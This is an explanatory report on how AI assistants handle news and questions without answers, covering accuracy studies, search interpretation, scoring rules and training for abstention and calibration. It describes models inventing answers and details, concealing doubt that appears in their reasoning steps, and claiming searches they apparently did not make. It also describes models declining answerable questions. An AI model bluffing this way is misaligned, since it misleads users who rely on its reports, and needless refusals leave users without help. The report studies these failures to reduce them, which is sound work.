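The pages a search returns may explain why. People seldom publish a page to say that nobody knows something. Only 13–22% of the documents that models retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that the question had no answer. Models abstained correctly at least 89% of the time when they retrieved only documents of that kind, and at most 20% of the time when they retrieved only documents that seemed to support an answer. This doesn't prove that the documents caused the difference, because questions with pages saying they have no answer may also be easier to recognise as unanswerable. Adding ten artificial documents per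 question that indicated it had no answer raised the abstention rate by only 3.6 percentage points.

Telling six models that abstention was an acceptable response worked better, raising correct abstention from 50% to 60% while lowering accuracy on the answerable questions by 1.5 points. That trade-off suits an assistant that handles news, because many questions about news have no answer yet. Developers should also test long conversations, because GPT-4o-mini abstained less reliably after a run of answerable questions. A user who has received several good answers may therefore be more likely to get an invented one.

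### Judging the sources

The largest study of how assistants handle news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public service broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* reports that 45% of replies had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious sourcing problems, and 20% had accuracy problems such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76% of its replies, mostly because of poor sourcing.

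NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is more encouraging. NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery. Russia had actually shelled it, and every chatbot corrected the premise. The chatbots let falsehoods pass unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, while the AI summaries above search results did so more often. Google objected that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that few people ask such questions.

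In a five-month trial, Full Fact (2026) asked Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT neutral questions about claims it was checking, before and after publishing each fact check. It recorded 39 major errors. *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, in The Straits Times, reports that four chatbots also did poorly when the startup Forum AI asked them more than 3,100 questions.

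| Study | What the testers asked about | Who judged the replies | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU, October 2025 | News and current affairs | Journalists | 45% had a significant issue |
| The Straits Times on Forum AI, May 2026 | Elections, health care, foreign affairs and other news | Forum AI's own model | Nearly 36% of election answers had a factual error |
| NPR, August 2026 | False stories from three governments | NPR, using NewsGuard's fact checks | Chatbots debunked about 75% |
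| Full Fact, August 2026 | Fake content and false claims online | Full Fact | 39 major errors |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counted as a failure. In the EBU study, a reply with accurate facts could still be counted as having a significant issue if it lacked an attribution. Since 45% of replies had some significant issue and 20% had accuracy problems, at least 25% had an issue of another kind. The accuracy figure is closer to NPR's result, in which chatbots failed to debunk about a quarter of the false stories.

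The questions also differed in how likely a search was to find a rebuttal. State propaganda draws journalists' attention, so a search for one of NPR's stories would probably return one. For some of Full Fact's questions, a search before the fact check was published might have returned only the false claim. Errors made after it was published are harder to excuse, because a rebuttal was available and the chatbot either missed or misread it.

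Each study also has limits. All of NPR's questions contained a falsehood, so a chatbot that rejected every unfamiliar claim would have scored 100%. The habit that led ChatGPT to deny a real event in January would have helped it here. NPR asked 30 questions, all in English, so the margin of error for a chatbot that debunks 75% of the falsehoods is about 15 points either way. Full Fact's count of 39 errors doesn't give an error rate, since 39 would be about 10% of 400 replies but 1% of 4,000. The EBU tested products that are now at least a year old, and it has a stake in the result because it is pressing regulators to enforce the law on AI companies. A Polish readership-research organisation repeated the EBU study and got similar results, according to *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026).

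Counting the sources a chatbot cites doesn't show how well it judged them. Forum AI found that 35% of answers about foreign policy cited state-controlled media. But a Chinese state newspaper is a reasonable source for what the Chinese government claims, even though it's a poor source for whether the claim is true. ChatGPT made this distinction in an example from NPR. When testers asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, it replied that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data.

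Several reports of the same event may also rest on one source. Suppose the odds that an event happened are 1 to 20 before the assistant searches, and that each outlet is ten times as likely to report it if it happened. After three independent reports, the odds are

(1/20) × 10 × 10 × 10 = 50 to 1,

a probability of 98%. If two of the outlets copied the third, only one factor of 10 applies. The odds are then 1 to 2, or 33%. An assistant that counts links will therefore be too confident whenever a single news agency supplies all of them. It should check whether each report cites its own witnesses, documents or officials.

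### Stating what the search found

An assistant can find good sources and still fail to convey what it found. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Most readers therefore learn what a source is and how old it is only if the assistant says so in the text. A link can also make a weak claim look more reliable than it is. Forum AI found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were also the most likely to contain buried factual errors.

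Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom organisation, asked chatbots directly for news from Russian outlets under EU sanctions. Playtech's *ChatGPT, Grok și Claude au distribuit știri din presa rusă sancționată* reports that some of the systems found pages mentioning the sanctions and kept searching, but did not always include a warning in the final reply.

The table gives wording for four possible outcomes of a search. In this invented example, a user asks on 10 November whether the ferry to an island called Skerra has stopped running.

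| What the search found | Example reply |
|---|---|
| Several independent sources confirm it | "Yes. The ferry company announced on 7 November that the service had ended, and the harbour's own notice of 8 November confirms that the last boat has sailed." |
| One source reports it | "The *Skerra Courier* reported on 7 November that the service had ended. I haven't found independent confirmation, so check with the ferry company before you travel." |
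| Credible sources disagree | "The *Skerra Courier* reported on 7 November that the service had ended, but the company said on 8 November that boats were still running. I can't tell which is right." |
| Nothing relevant turned up | "I searched today for news of the Skerra ferry and found nothing about a closure. A local announcement might not appear in my results, so check with the ferry company." |

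The assistant should describe a matter as disputed only when both sides have some evidence. For example, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine for shelling a monastery, but a reply saying "sources disagree about who shelled it" would have misled the reader. A better reply would say that Russia shelled the monastery and that these outlets falsely blame Ukraine.

An assistant should give the date of the information itself, which may be much older than the page or the search. In Full Fact's daily test, Gemini and Claude sometimes gave the weekly payment for some asylum seekers as £8.86, although the rate had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. The old figure could just as easily have come from an old web page as from the model's memory. If the replies had included the date the £8.86 rate took effect, readers could have seen that it needed checking.

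If the assistant works something out from its sources, it should show how. On 4 August, Gemini reported that 12,210 migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. As TRT Haber explains, Gemini had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from a total of 14,526 that also included 1 August. The answer was therefore wrong, although the subtraction was correct. If Gemini had written "14,526 by 1 August, minus 2,316 in July", a careful reader could have found the extra day.

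### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds nothing shows only that it returned no relevant page at that time. As with a missing record in the training text, how much this counts against an event depends on how likely the search was to find a report of it if it had happened. Suppose the assistant starts with a 50% chance that the Skerra ferry has stopped. If its search would find a real closure 90% of the time, an empty result lowers the chance to 9%. If it would find one only 30% of the time, because the island's news appears mainly on a noticeboard and a local Facebook page, the chance is still 41%. It would be a mistake to conclude from the second search that the ferry is still running, and the assistant usually doesn't know which kind of search it has made.

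Search results can omit whole news organisations. The Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, asked four AI tools about current affairs and recorded which publishers they cited. City AM's *ChatGPT sidelines BBC as AI news skews sources* reports that ChatGPT and Gemini cited the BBC in none of their answers, while Google's AI Overviews cited it in 52.5%. Some publishers block AI companies from using their content, and others license it. If only the BBC had reported an event, ChatGPT might have told a user that there was no news of it.

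The language of a search also matters. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that he had seen conspiracy theories whose only published rebuttal was in Turkish. An assistant that searched only in English would have missed that rebuttal. For an event a few minutes old, there may be no report in any language. If the search tool fails, the assistant should say that it couldn't search, because "I found nothing" would imply that it had looked.

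To say that something did not happen, the assistant needs a source that supports the denial, such as a timetable showing that the ferry sailed this morning. It also needs to search before it describes what has been reported. Perplexity told WIRED that no "credible reporting or official records" supported the account of Maduro's capture, which sounds like the result of a thorough search. If the answer relied on old data, as the company's explanation suggests it may have, Perplexity had no basis for describing that morning's reporting.

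Chatbots seldom give the fourth reply in the table unprompted. When the Open Data Institute tested chatbots with more than 22,000 prompts about British public services, they rarely admitted that they didn't know and attempted every question, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. A developer should therefore state in the prompt that "I couldn't find this" is an acceptable result of a search.

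Before giving that reply, the assistant should try again with different words, and in the local language if the event is abroad. Caulfield finds that asking a chatbot to take a second look at the evidence usually improves its answer. But the assistant should probably limit its searches, because further searches eventually stopped improving o4-mini's answers and made it less likely to admit that a question had no answer. Two or three attempts are probably enough for a simple question about whether something happened. If the user asks again later the same day, the assistant should run a new search, because an announcement may have appeared since the last one.

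## Training a model to say when it does not know

When an assistant can't search, or its search finds nothing, it has to guess or admit that it doesn't know. A developer can prompt the model to admit this, but GPT-4o and Gemma 3 4B responded very differently to the same request. Developers who can retrain a model can also change how readily it admits ignorance.

### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues linked a base model's minimum error rate to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text, because that share indicates how many other facts never appear. This reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of observations seen exactly once to approximate the chance that the next one will be new. If a person's birthday is missing from the training text, a model that guesses it has one right answer and 364 wrong ones to choose from.

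A base model will get many such facts wrong, but an assistant doesn't have to. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. Post-training could move a model towards that behaviour. They argue that it often doesn't because developers want high scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

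Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and tell the model how many. The instructions would state a confidence threshold, t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying this by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore raises the expected score only if p is greater than t.

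At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two-thirds.) The table shows how the best choice for the same model changes with the threshold.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Better choice |
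|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Stating a confidence threshold lets one model suit different purposes. A model that is 60% confident could suggest when a pub closes but decline to give a drug dose. Testers can check whether the model follows the threshold by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing how often it answers and how often it is wrong. Kalai and colleagues call this property behavioural calibration.

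In OpenAI's own SimpleQA results, which of two models scores higher depends on the penalty for wrong answers. With no penalty, o4-mini beats the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini by 24 to 22 per hundred questions. If each wrong answer loses a point, o4-mini scores 24 − 75 = −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26 = −4. The newer model wins at any penalty above about 0.04 points. But it was right on only 46% of the questions it attempted, so with a one-point penalty it would have scored slightly better by declining them all. Both models date from 2025, and OpenAI's current models may behave differently.

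### Would new scoring be enough?

The same figures are evidence against the strongest version of the argument, that benchmark scoring forces developers to reward guesses. OpenAI's newer model declined more than half the questions, although most popular benchmarks would give it no credit for declining. Developers can therefore train a model to abstain if they accept a slightly lower leaderboard score, though the lower score may make them reluctant.

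Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding a few specialised hallucination tests will have much effect while the main tests still reward guessing. They want thresholds in the benchmarks that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair software. They also argue that search does not solve the problem, because a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards a guess whenever the search fails.

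The rule is crude because it sorts replies only into right, wrong and "I don't know", so it penalizes one wrong date as much as an invented biography. Kalai and colleagues accept this, but reply that three categories are at least better than two. For recent events, the rule lacks a category for answers flagged with a date, such as "Maduro, as of September 2024". That answer is neither a plain claim about the present nor an abstention, so a tester would have to decide separately how much credit it deserves.

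The rule works only if the model can estimate its own chance of being right. Fifteen months after its cutoff, a model might be 95% sure of the names of heads of government when only about 70% of them are still correct. At a threshold of 0.9, where a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, it would answer every time and average 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2 points. The developer would see from the score that something was wrong, but the model also has to learn to become less confident as time passes.

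### Fine-tuning on examples of abstention

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples. The simplest way to teach a model to say when it does not know is to include questions with "I don't know" as the answer. Because the questions that should get this answer differ from model to model, the developer first asks the model each question and compares its reply with the known answer. The developer then keeps the plain answer for questions the model got right and uses a reply that expresses doubt for those it got wrong.

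*R-Tuning* (2023) tried this approach on open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Its main version trains the model to express its uncertainty along with its answer. A variant replaces the answer with a refusal such as "I do not know the answer." The variant refused a very high share of unanswerable test questions, while conventionally fine-tuned models seldom refused them. The main version is closer to what an assistant needs for recent events, because it flags a doubtful answer instead of withholding it.

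Training on refusals can also make a model decline questions it could have answered. Li, Tang and Yang (2024), in *Know the Unknown*, trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to notice when a supplied passage didn't contain the answer, as happens when an assistant's search returns a related but unhelpful page. They created such cases by swapping passages between related questions, so that a question about the discovery of the photoelectric effect in 1887 might come with a passage about its theory in 1905. In the first stage of training, the model learned only to label each pair of question and passage "Sufficient" or "Insufficient".

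| Version of the model | Correct on answerable questions | Correctly declined unanswerable ones |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 58.3% |
| After the first stage | 52.4% | 84.4% |
| After the first stage and ordinary question-answering practice | 77.0% | 20.9% |
| After both stages | 79.7% | 93.0% |

The first stage taught the model to decline more often, but the model also lost a third of its correct answers. Ordinary practice restored most of those answers but left the model worse at declining than it was before the first stage. The researchers suspected that the first stage had made the model less attentive to its instructions, so their second stage used 300 ordinary questions with extra requirements, such as a word limit, and trained the model to check that its reply met all of them. This recovered the lost accuracy and further increased correct refusals.

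But the result depended on the instructions. In another test, the model had to answer first and then add a verdict on whether the passage was sufficient. The fully trained version identified 66% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 84% after the first stage alone. Developers should therefore test refusals under several instructions, including some that the training examples didn't use.

*Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that refusal training is fragile because a model can learn to refuse in familiar settings without learning to judge its own reasoning. The researchers instead trained models to compare pieces of reasoning. Three models of different sizes produced solutions to 8,556 maths problems. A larger model judged each pair of solutions eight times, and the researchers kept the pairs on which at least five verdicts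 agreed. The model being trained learned to reproduce these comparisons before its usual maths training.

This raised the abstention score of a 14-billion-parameter model by 5.6 points and its maths score by 2.2 points compared with the standard procedure. The abstention score (F1) combines the share of unanswerable questions the model declines with the share of its refusals that are justified. The gain is moderate but useful, because accuracy didn't fall. However, the method doesn't teach a model anything about dates. Solutions to maths problems don't go out of date, so a model could get better at judging reasoning and still confidently name last year's prime minister as the current one.

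### Preference training on invented events

Real news is awkward to use for this training because the developer often can't tell which events the model has already read about, and today's news will be in the next model's training text. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, avoid both problems by inventing future events. They mainly aim to insert new facts into a model, but they also train it to recognise where its new knowledge stops.

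The fictional world covers 2030 to 2035 and contains 41 sets of linked facts about events such as a World Cup, a typhoon in Japan and a British general election. Language models drafted the events, and people checked them for contradictions, such as two disasters in the same place at the same time. Building the world took about 350 hours.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then wrote news articles about the events, and the model trained on them as ordinary text. GPT-4.1 also wrote questions with two replies each, one preferred and one rejected. The replies treat December 2035 as the model's knowledge cutoff.

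| What the question is about | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| An event in the articles | The correct answer, with reasoning | An outdated answer, an invented one, or an abstention |
| A very specific detail the articles don't give | What the model knows about the event, and a statement that it lacks the detail | An invented detail |
| An event dated 2030–2035 that isn't in the articles | The model has no record of the event | A confident invented account |
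| An event dated 2036 or later | The event is after the model's cutoff, so it can't answer | A confident invented account |

The last two rows train the model to give different reasons for not answering. If someone asks about a flood in 2033, the model should say that it has no record of one, which is some evidence that the flood did not happen. For a flood dated 2037, a missing record would not be evidence either way, so the preferred reply gives the cutoff as the reason. The first row trains the model not to use the cutoff as an excuse. Some of its rejected replies cite a cutoff or a missing record even though the articles contain the answer.

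The training method is direct preference optimisation. It compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before this stage. For each pair of replies, it minimises

−log σ(β × [log(P(preferred)/P₀(preferred)) − log(P(rejected)/P₀(rejected))]),

where P is the probability the model now gives a reply, P₀ is the probability the frozen copy gives it, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The researchers set β, which scales the comparison, to 0.1. At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. As the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one, the bracket grows. At 20, the loss is only about 0.13, and the model gains little by changing further.

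The researchers tested abstention with 258 questions about unknown events and overly specific details. After they inserted 542 facts, correct abstention rose from 81.0% to 83.3% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 66.7% to 74.8% in Gemma 3 4B, but fell from 77.1% to 65.9% in Olmo 3 7B. The models correctly answered 65% to 79% of the questions about the new events. The method can therefore teach a model new facts without making it more likely to invent others, but developers can't assume this outcome, given the drop in Olmo.

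The order of the examples also had a large effect. The researchers mixed their pairs with general examples of good replies to preserve the model's other skills. In an experiment with 150 facts, alternating between the two kinds at every training step produced a model that answered 89.5% of the event questions correctly but abstained on only 2.9% of those it should have declined. Alternating in longer blocks raised abstention to 82.9% but lowered accuracy to 77.9%, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have picked the first model.

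A real assistant needs training data that matches its real cutoff, because a model trained on this material would treat the fictional World Cup as history. The researchers designed the events so that users of the data can change the dates. Those users would still need to check what the model has learned, because the correct response to every question dated 2036 or later is to abstain, and a model could get those questions right by reacting only to the year.

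### Rewarding accurate confidence

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For subjects such as maths, the usual score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which creates the same incentive to guess as the benchmarks do. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, adds a score for confidence. After reasoning about a question, the model gives an answer and a number q between 0 and 1 for how sure it is. The reward is

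c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared part is the Brier score, a standard way to score forecasts. A correct answer given with full confidence earns 1 point, and a wrong one given with full confidence loses 1 point. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns nothing and loses nothing.

The Brier score rewards honesty because of the square. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states q, the expected loss is

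p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

If a model states confidence q in an answer whose true chance of being right is p, its expected squared-error loss is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The stated confidence affects only the first term, which is zero when the model states its true chance of being right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, while claiming certainty raises it to 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40.

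If the developer used the plain distance between q and c as the penalty instead of its square, the model would learn to claim certainty about any answer that was more likely right than wrong. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% would give an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, while claiming certainty would give 0.40.

The full reward must also encourage correct answers. If the model reports its confidence q honestly, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p², where p is the chance that its answer is right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right gets 0.36 on average, and one with a 30% chance gets 0.09, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting that likelihood honestly.

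A logarithmic penalty also rewards honesty, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of current methods, explains that it can backfire because it has no upper limit. If an answer has a 60% chance of being correct and the model honestly states 60% confidence, the average logarithmic penalty is about 0.67, so the expected reward is 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07. The model would get a higher reward, 0, by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, and under it an honest attempt never has a negative expected reward.

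*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse and that the new reward substantially improved it without reducing accuracy, both on the kinds of questions used in training and on others. The method also did better than a separate program trained to assign confidence afterwards. Li, Zhou and colleagues object that stating a confidence takes extra time and that a low figure often gives the user a warning they can't act on. That objection is reasonable for a maths problem, where the user may have no other way to find the answer, but it is weaker for recent events, because someone who learns that a name or price is only 70% certain can look it up.

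The reward doesn't depend on dates, so the developer has to choose questions whose answers do. For example, the training could include questions about current officeholders, with a different date in each prompt and the answer graded against a list that was correct on that date. If the list didn't match the date, the model would learn to ignore the date. If one in four heads of government leaves office each year, about 87% of the names the model learned should still be right six months after the cutoff and about 70% after fifteen months. A model that stated 87% confidence at six months and 70% at fifteen would earn a higher reward than one that stated 95% both times.

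The model also needs a way to turn its confidence into words. A developer could have it state answers above 95% confidence plainly, flag those between 30% and 95% as uncertain, and otherwise reply that it doesn't know. This reward alone doesn't encourage a model to abstain, because even an answer with a 2% chance of being right has a slightly positive expected reward.

### How later training weakens abstention

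A model can lose its ability to abstain when its developer later trains it for something else. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on over 35,000 questions without a definite answer. Some had false premises or left out essential information. Others were "stale", meaning the correct answer had changed since the models' cutoffs. A caveat counted as abstention, so a model could succeed on a stale question by warning that its answer might be out of date.

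The clearest drops in abstention came from training models to reason. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, and developers often train it with rewards for correct results. The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they came from, and found that abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models. It fell even in maths and science, where those models were strongest. When a problem was missing a figure, they often made one up and solved the problem with it. Doubt often appeared in the written steps but not in the final answer.

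The researchers also tested the open Tülu 3 models after each stage of post-training. Training on example conversations and on preferences improved abstention on most kinds of question, but the final stage, which rewarded verifiably correct results, reduced it again. This is what we would expect if Kalai and colleagues are right, and it is more direct evidence for their argument than the scoring rules of public benchmarks.

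Larger models were not noticeably better at abstaining. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters did about as well as the version with 8 billion. On the stale questions, models that were more accurate overall tended to abstain less. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models, without significantly increasing needless abstention.

These models all date from early 2025 or earlier, and the direct comparison of reasoning models covers only two pairs. Newer results are mixed. Li, Zhou and colleagues ran the same benchmark on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before and after standard training in maths reasoning. When the prompt asked the model to abstain if necessary, its F1 score fell from 70.2 to 64.7. Without that request, the score rose from 54.2 to 60.8. The base model had no assistant training, so part of the rise may have come from learning to follow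 a question-and-answer format. The fall suggests that the trained model was less responsive to the kind of instruction developers put in system prompts.

Training on new facts can do even more damage. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) took two open models that reliably admitted ignorance and fine-tuned them on new information. One question asked whose death Cardinal Kevin Farrell announced on 21 April 2025. The answer is Pope Francis, who died after the model's cutoff. The original model replied that it wasn't aware of any such announcement. After ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated fictional data, it answered, "The death of a 14-year-old boy." A version trained with LoRA, a method that uses less computing power and adds a small number of new parameters, gave Ringo Starr as the answer.

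The researchers looked at the models' activations for an explanation. In the original model, questions about familiar facts and questions about fictional ones produced clearly different patterns. After ordinary fine-tuning on one fictional dataset, the difference disappeared, even for a second fictional dataset the model had never seen. The training seems to have taught the model that questions about unfamiliar names are generally answerable.

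SEAT tries to prevent this in two ways. It freezes most of the model's parameters, chosen at random, which limits how far its behaviour can drift. It also makes a copy of each training example with an invented name in place of the real subject, and penalises the model if its predictions for the altered example differ from the original model's:

total loss = loss on the new facts + γ × difference from the original model on altered examples,

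where γ sets the strength of the penalty. If the model learns when a certain politician resigned, it should still react to an unknown politician's name as it did before.

The researchers trained the models on news from January to June 2025. People then judged how often the models said they did not know when a question was unanswerable, and the table shows the results.

| Training method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
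|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0% | 0% |
| LoRA | 0% | 5.8% |
| R-Tuning | 0% | 6.8% |
| Mixing in examples of unknown questions | 65.4% | 78.0% |
| SEAT | 97.7% | 100% |

Every method taught the models the new facts almost perfectly, so a test of those facts alone would have shown no difference. The collapse is especially relevant to recent events because a developer might fine-tune an assistant on each month's news. The assistant would then know more about that month but be more likely to make up answers about anything the training had left out. For each update, the developer would need to use either a method like SEAT or examples of abstention, and then measure the effective cutoff again.

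Models can also abstain when they should answer. Zheng and colleagues found that models given the new facts in their prompts still abstained on 44% of questions about an event's consequences. An assistant that did the same would decline to explain a news report it had just found. A test of abstention should therefore include questions the model can answer, some from memory and some from a supplied source.

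### Building examples for recent events

None of these methods comes with ready-made examples for an assistant that people ask about the news. Suppose a developer is training a model whose effective cutoff is April 2025. The prompt gives the date as 10 November 2025, and the assistant has no search tool. The developer could write preference pairs for the kinds of claim that cause the most trouble.

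| User's message | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| A question about a settled fact | The fact, stated plainly | The same fact with a warning that it may be out of date |
| A question about who holds an office | The name as of April 2025, with a note that it may have changed | The name alone, or a refusal to give one |
| A report of a real event from August 2025 | The model can't tell whether it happened | A denial |
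| A report of an invented event from August 2025 | The model can't tell whether it happened | An explanation of how it happened |
| A report of an invented war in 2015 | It didn't happen, because the model would have a record of it | The model can't tell whether it happened |

The preferred reply is the same for the real and invented events from August because the model has no information to tell them apart. If the developer rewarded the model for confirming the real ones, it would have to learn those events from the training itself or guess from how plausible they sounded. It would then be most likely to accept the invented events that sounded plausible.

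The developer should also vary the date given in the training prompts. A prompt dated May 2025 needs a light caveat about an officeholder, while one dated two years later needs a stronger warning. If every example had the same date, the model could learn to attach one fixed sentence to any question about politics. It also helps to vary the wording of the caveats. Some countries and subjects can be kept out of the training set to test later whether the model applies the rule to questions it hasn't practised.

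Developers have to set the share of abstention examples by experiment. In Zheng and colleagues' test with 150 facts, raising it from 10% to 50% increased correct abstention by nearly 53% and cut accuracy on answerable questions by 6.2%. That might be a good trade for a news assistant, but a quiz app would probably need fewer abstention examples. Abstention training should come late in the process, and developers should repeat the same abstention test after any further training for reasoning or new facts.

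## Testing an assistant's flags against its accuracy and its readers

After rewriting a prompt or retraining a model, a developer needs to know whether the flags have become more useful. To test this, the developer should compare the flags with how often the answers are right, then check whether the flags help readers decide which answers to trust. Counting the flags isn't enough. The developer should also describe the test in enough detail for another team to repeat it.

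### Five sets of questions

In one example, a developer tests the model with an effective cutoff of April 2025 and a stated cutoff of August. The prompt gives the date as 10 November 2025, and the assistant has no search tool. The developer writes about 100 questions for each of five sets.

| Question set | What it covers | What a good reply does |
|---|---|---|
| Stable facts | Dates, places and definitions that don't change | Answers with no flag |
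| Well before the cutoff | Events from 2015 to 2022 | Answers plainly if the model knows; otherwise flags the doubtful detail or abstains |
| Just before the cutoff | Events from February to April 2025 | Answers plainly if the model knows; otherwise flags the doubtful detail or abstains |
| After the cutoff | Real events from September and October 2025 | Dates its information or says it can't tell |
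| Invented | Events that never happened, half dated 2018 and half dated October 2025 | Rejects the 2018 events and says it can't tell about the others |

The sets leave out May to August 2025, when the model's knowledge is patchy, because a right answer about those months could come from memory or luck.

Each set of real events should mix heavily reported events with obscure ones. If the older events were all famous and the recent ones all obscure, a model that hedged whenever an event was recent would flag the same questions as one that hedged only when it didn't know the answer. The developer should also test recent events with both questions and user reports. A question such as "Who is the finance minister?" has a right answer, so the developer can check whether the model's flags match its accuracy. A report such as "I read that the finance minister resigned in October" shows whether the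 assistant denies things it has no information about.

The invented events should resemble the real ones in place, subject and level of detail. To check this, the developer can ask a few people who haven't followed the news to guess which events are real. If they do much better than chance, the model could be using the same clues. The developer can also ask the model about the same invented event under both dates to see how the date alone changes its answer.

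Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, used pairs of this kind to study incomplete questions. They asked five open models 142 factual questions, once in full and once without the detail that identified the subject. But 14 of the questions referred to answer options that the prompt didn't include. Someone should read every question exactly as the model will receive it.

The developer should write down the scoring rules and planned comparisons before looking at any replies. They should also record the model version, the full prompt, the test dates and the temperature, a setting that controls how much replies vary between runs. Sadi and colleagues registered their plan publicly and listed nine departures from it, including never running a planned set of 30 questions about events after the models' cutoffs. Without the registration, readers wouldn't have known the set was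 missing.

### Labelling the replies

Two people should label the replies without knowing which model or prompt produced them. They record whether each reply gives a right answer, a wrong answer or no answer, and whether it includes a hedge, a date, a warning that the fact may have changed, or no flag. For reported events, they also record whether the assistant confirmed the event, denied it or did neither. Whoever labels the flags shouldn't see the answer key, because someone who knows an answer is wrong may read doubt into its wording.

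The developer can measure how well the two people agree with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two people each label 90% of replies as unflagged. They would agree on 82% of replies by chance. If they agree on 91%, kappa is only (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5, so they often disagree about which replies have a flag.

Sadi and colleagues had raters sort wording into three levels: hedged ("might"), qualified ("likely") and assertive ("definitely"). Agreement between the raters (kappa) was 0.498 at first and 1.0 after they reread the definitions and scored the replies again. A short practice round would probably have revealed the confusion about the definitions earlier. The scheme also puts plain statements in the same level as "likely", so a test of recent events that used it couldn't separate claims with this common flag from claims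 with no flag.

High agreement doesn't guarantee that the labels are right. The same raters agreed well on correctness (κ = 0.853), but both marked requests for clarification as wrong answers. A later audit changed 247 labels to abstentions. The developer should therefore check a sample from every category against the written rules before calculating any scores.

### Turning hedging words into numbers

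To compare wording with accuracy, the tester needs a number for each hedge, and readers' interpretations are the obvious source. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, had four language models write uncertain answers, then asked online workers to rate 10,000 of them from 0 to 100, with five ratings for each. They used some of the ratings to train a small program that scores new sentences. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 on the same sentences.

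Those figures make readers look more consistent than they are. The researchers removed ratings that were far from the average for their confidence level, which left only 12,762 of the 50,000. Some of the removed ratings were careless, such as a score of 100 for a refusal to answer, but others may have come from people who understood the hedge differently.

Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, cite studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. The word's meaning also depends on the subject. People took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it described deafness than when it described insomnia, even though the two conditions were equally common. A tester should therefore report a range as well as an average for each hedge, and collect ratings on the subjects the assistant covers.

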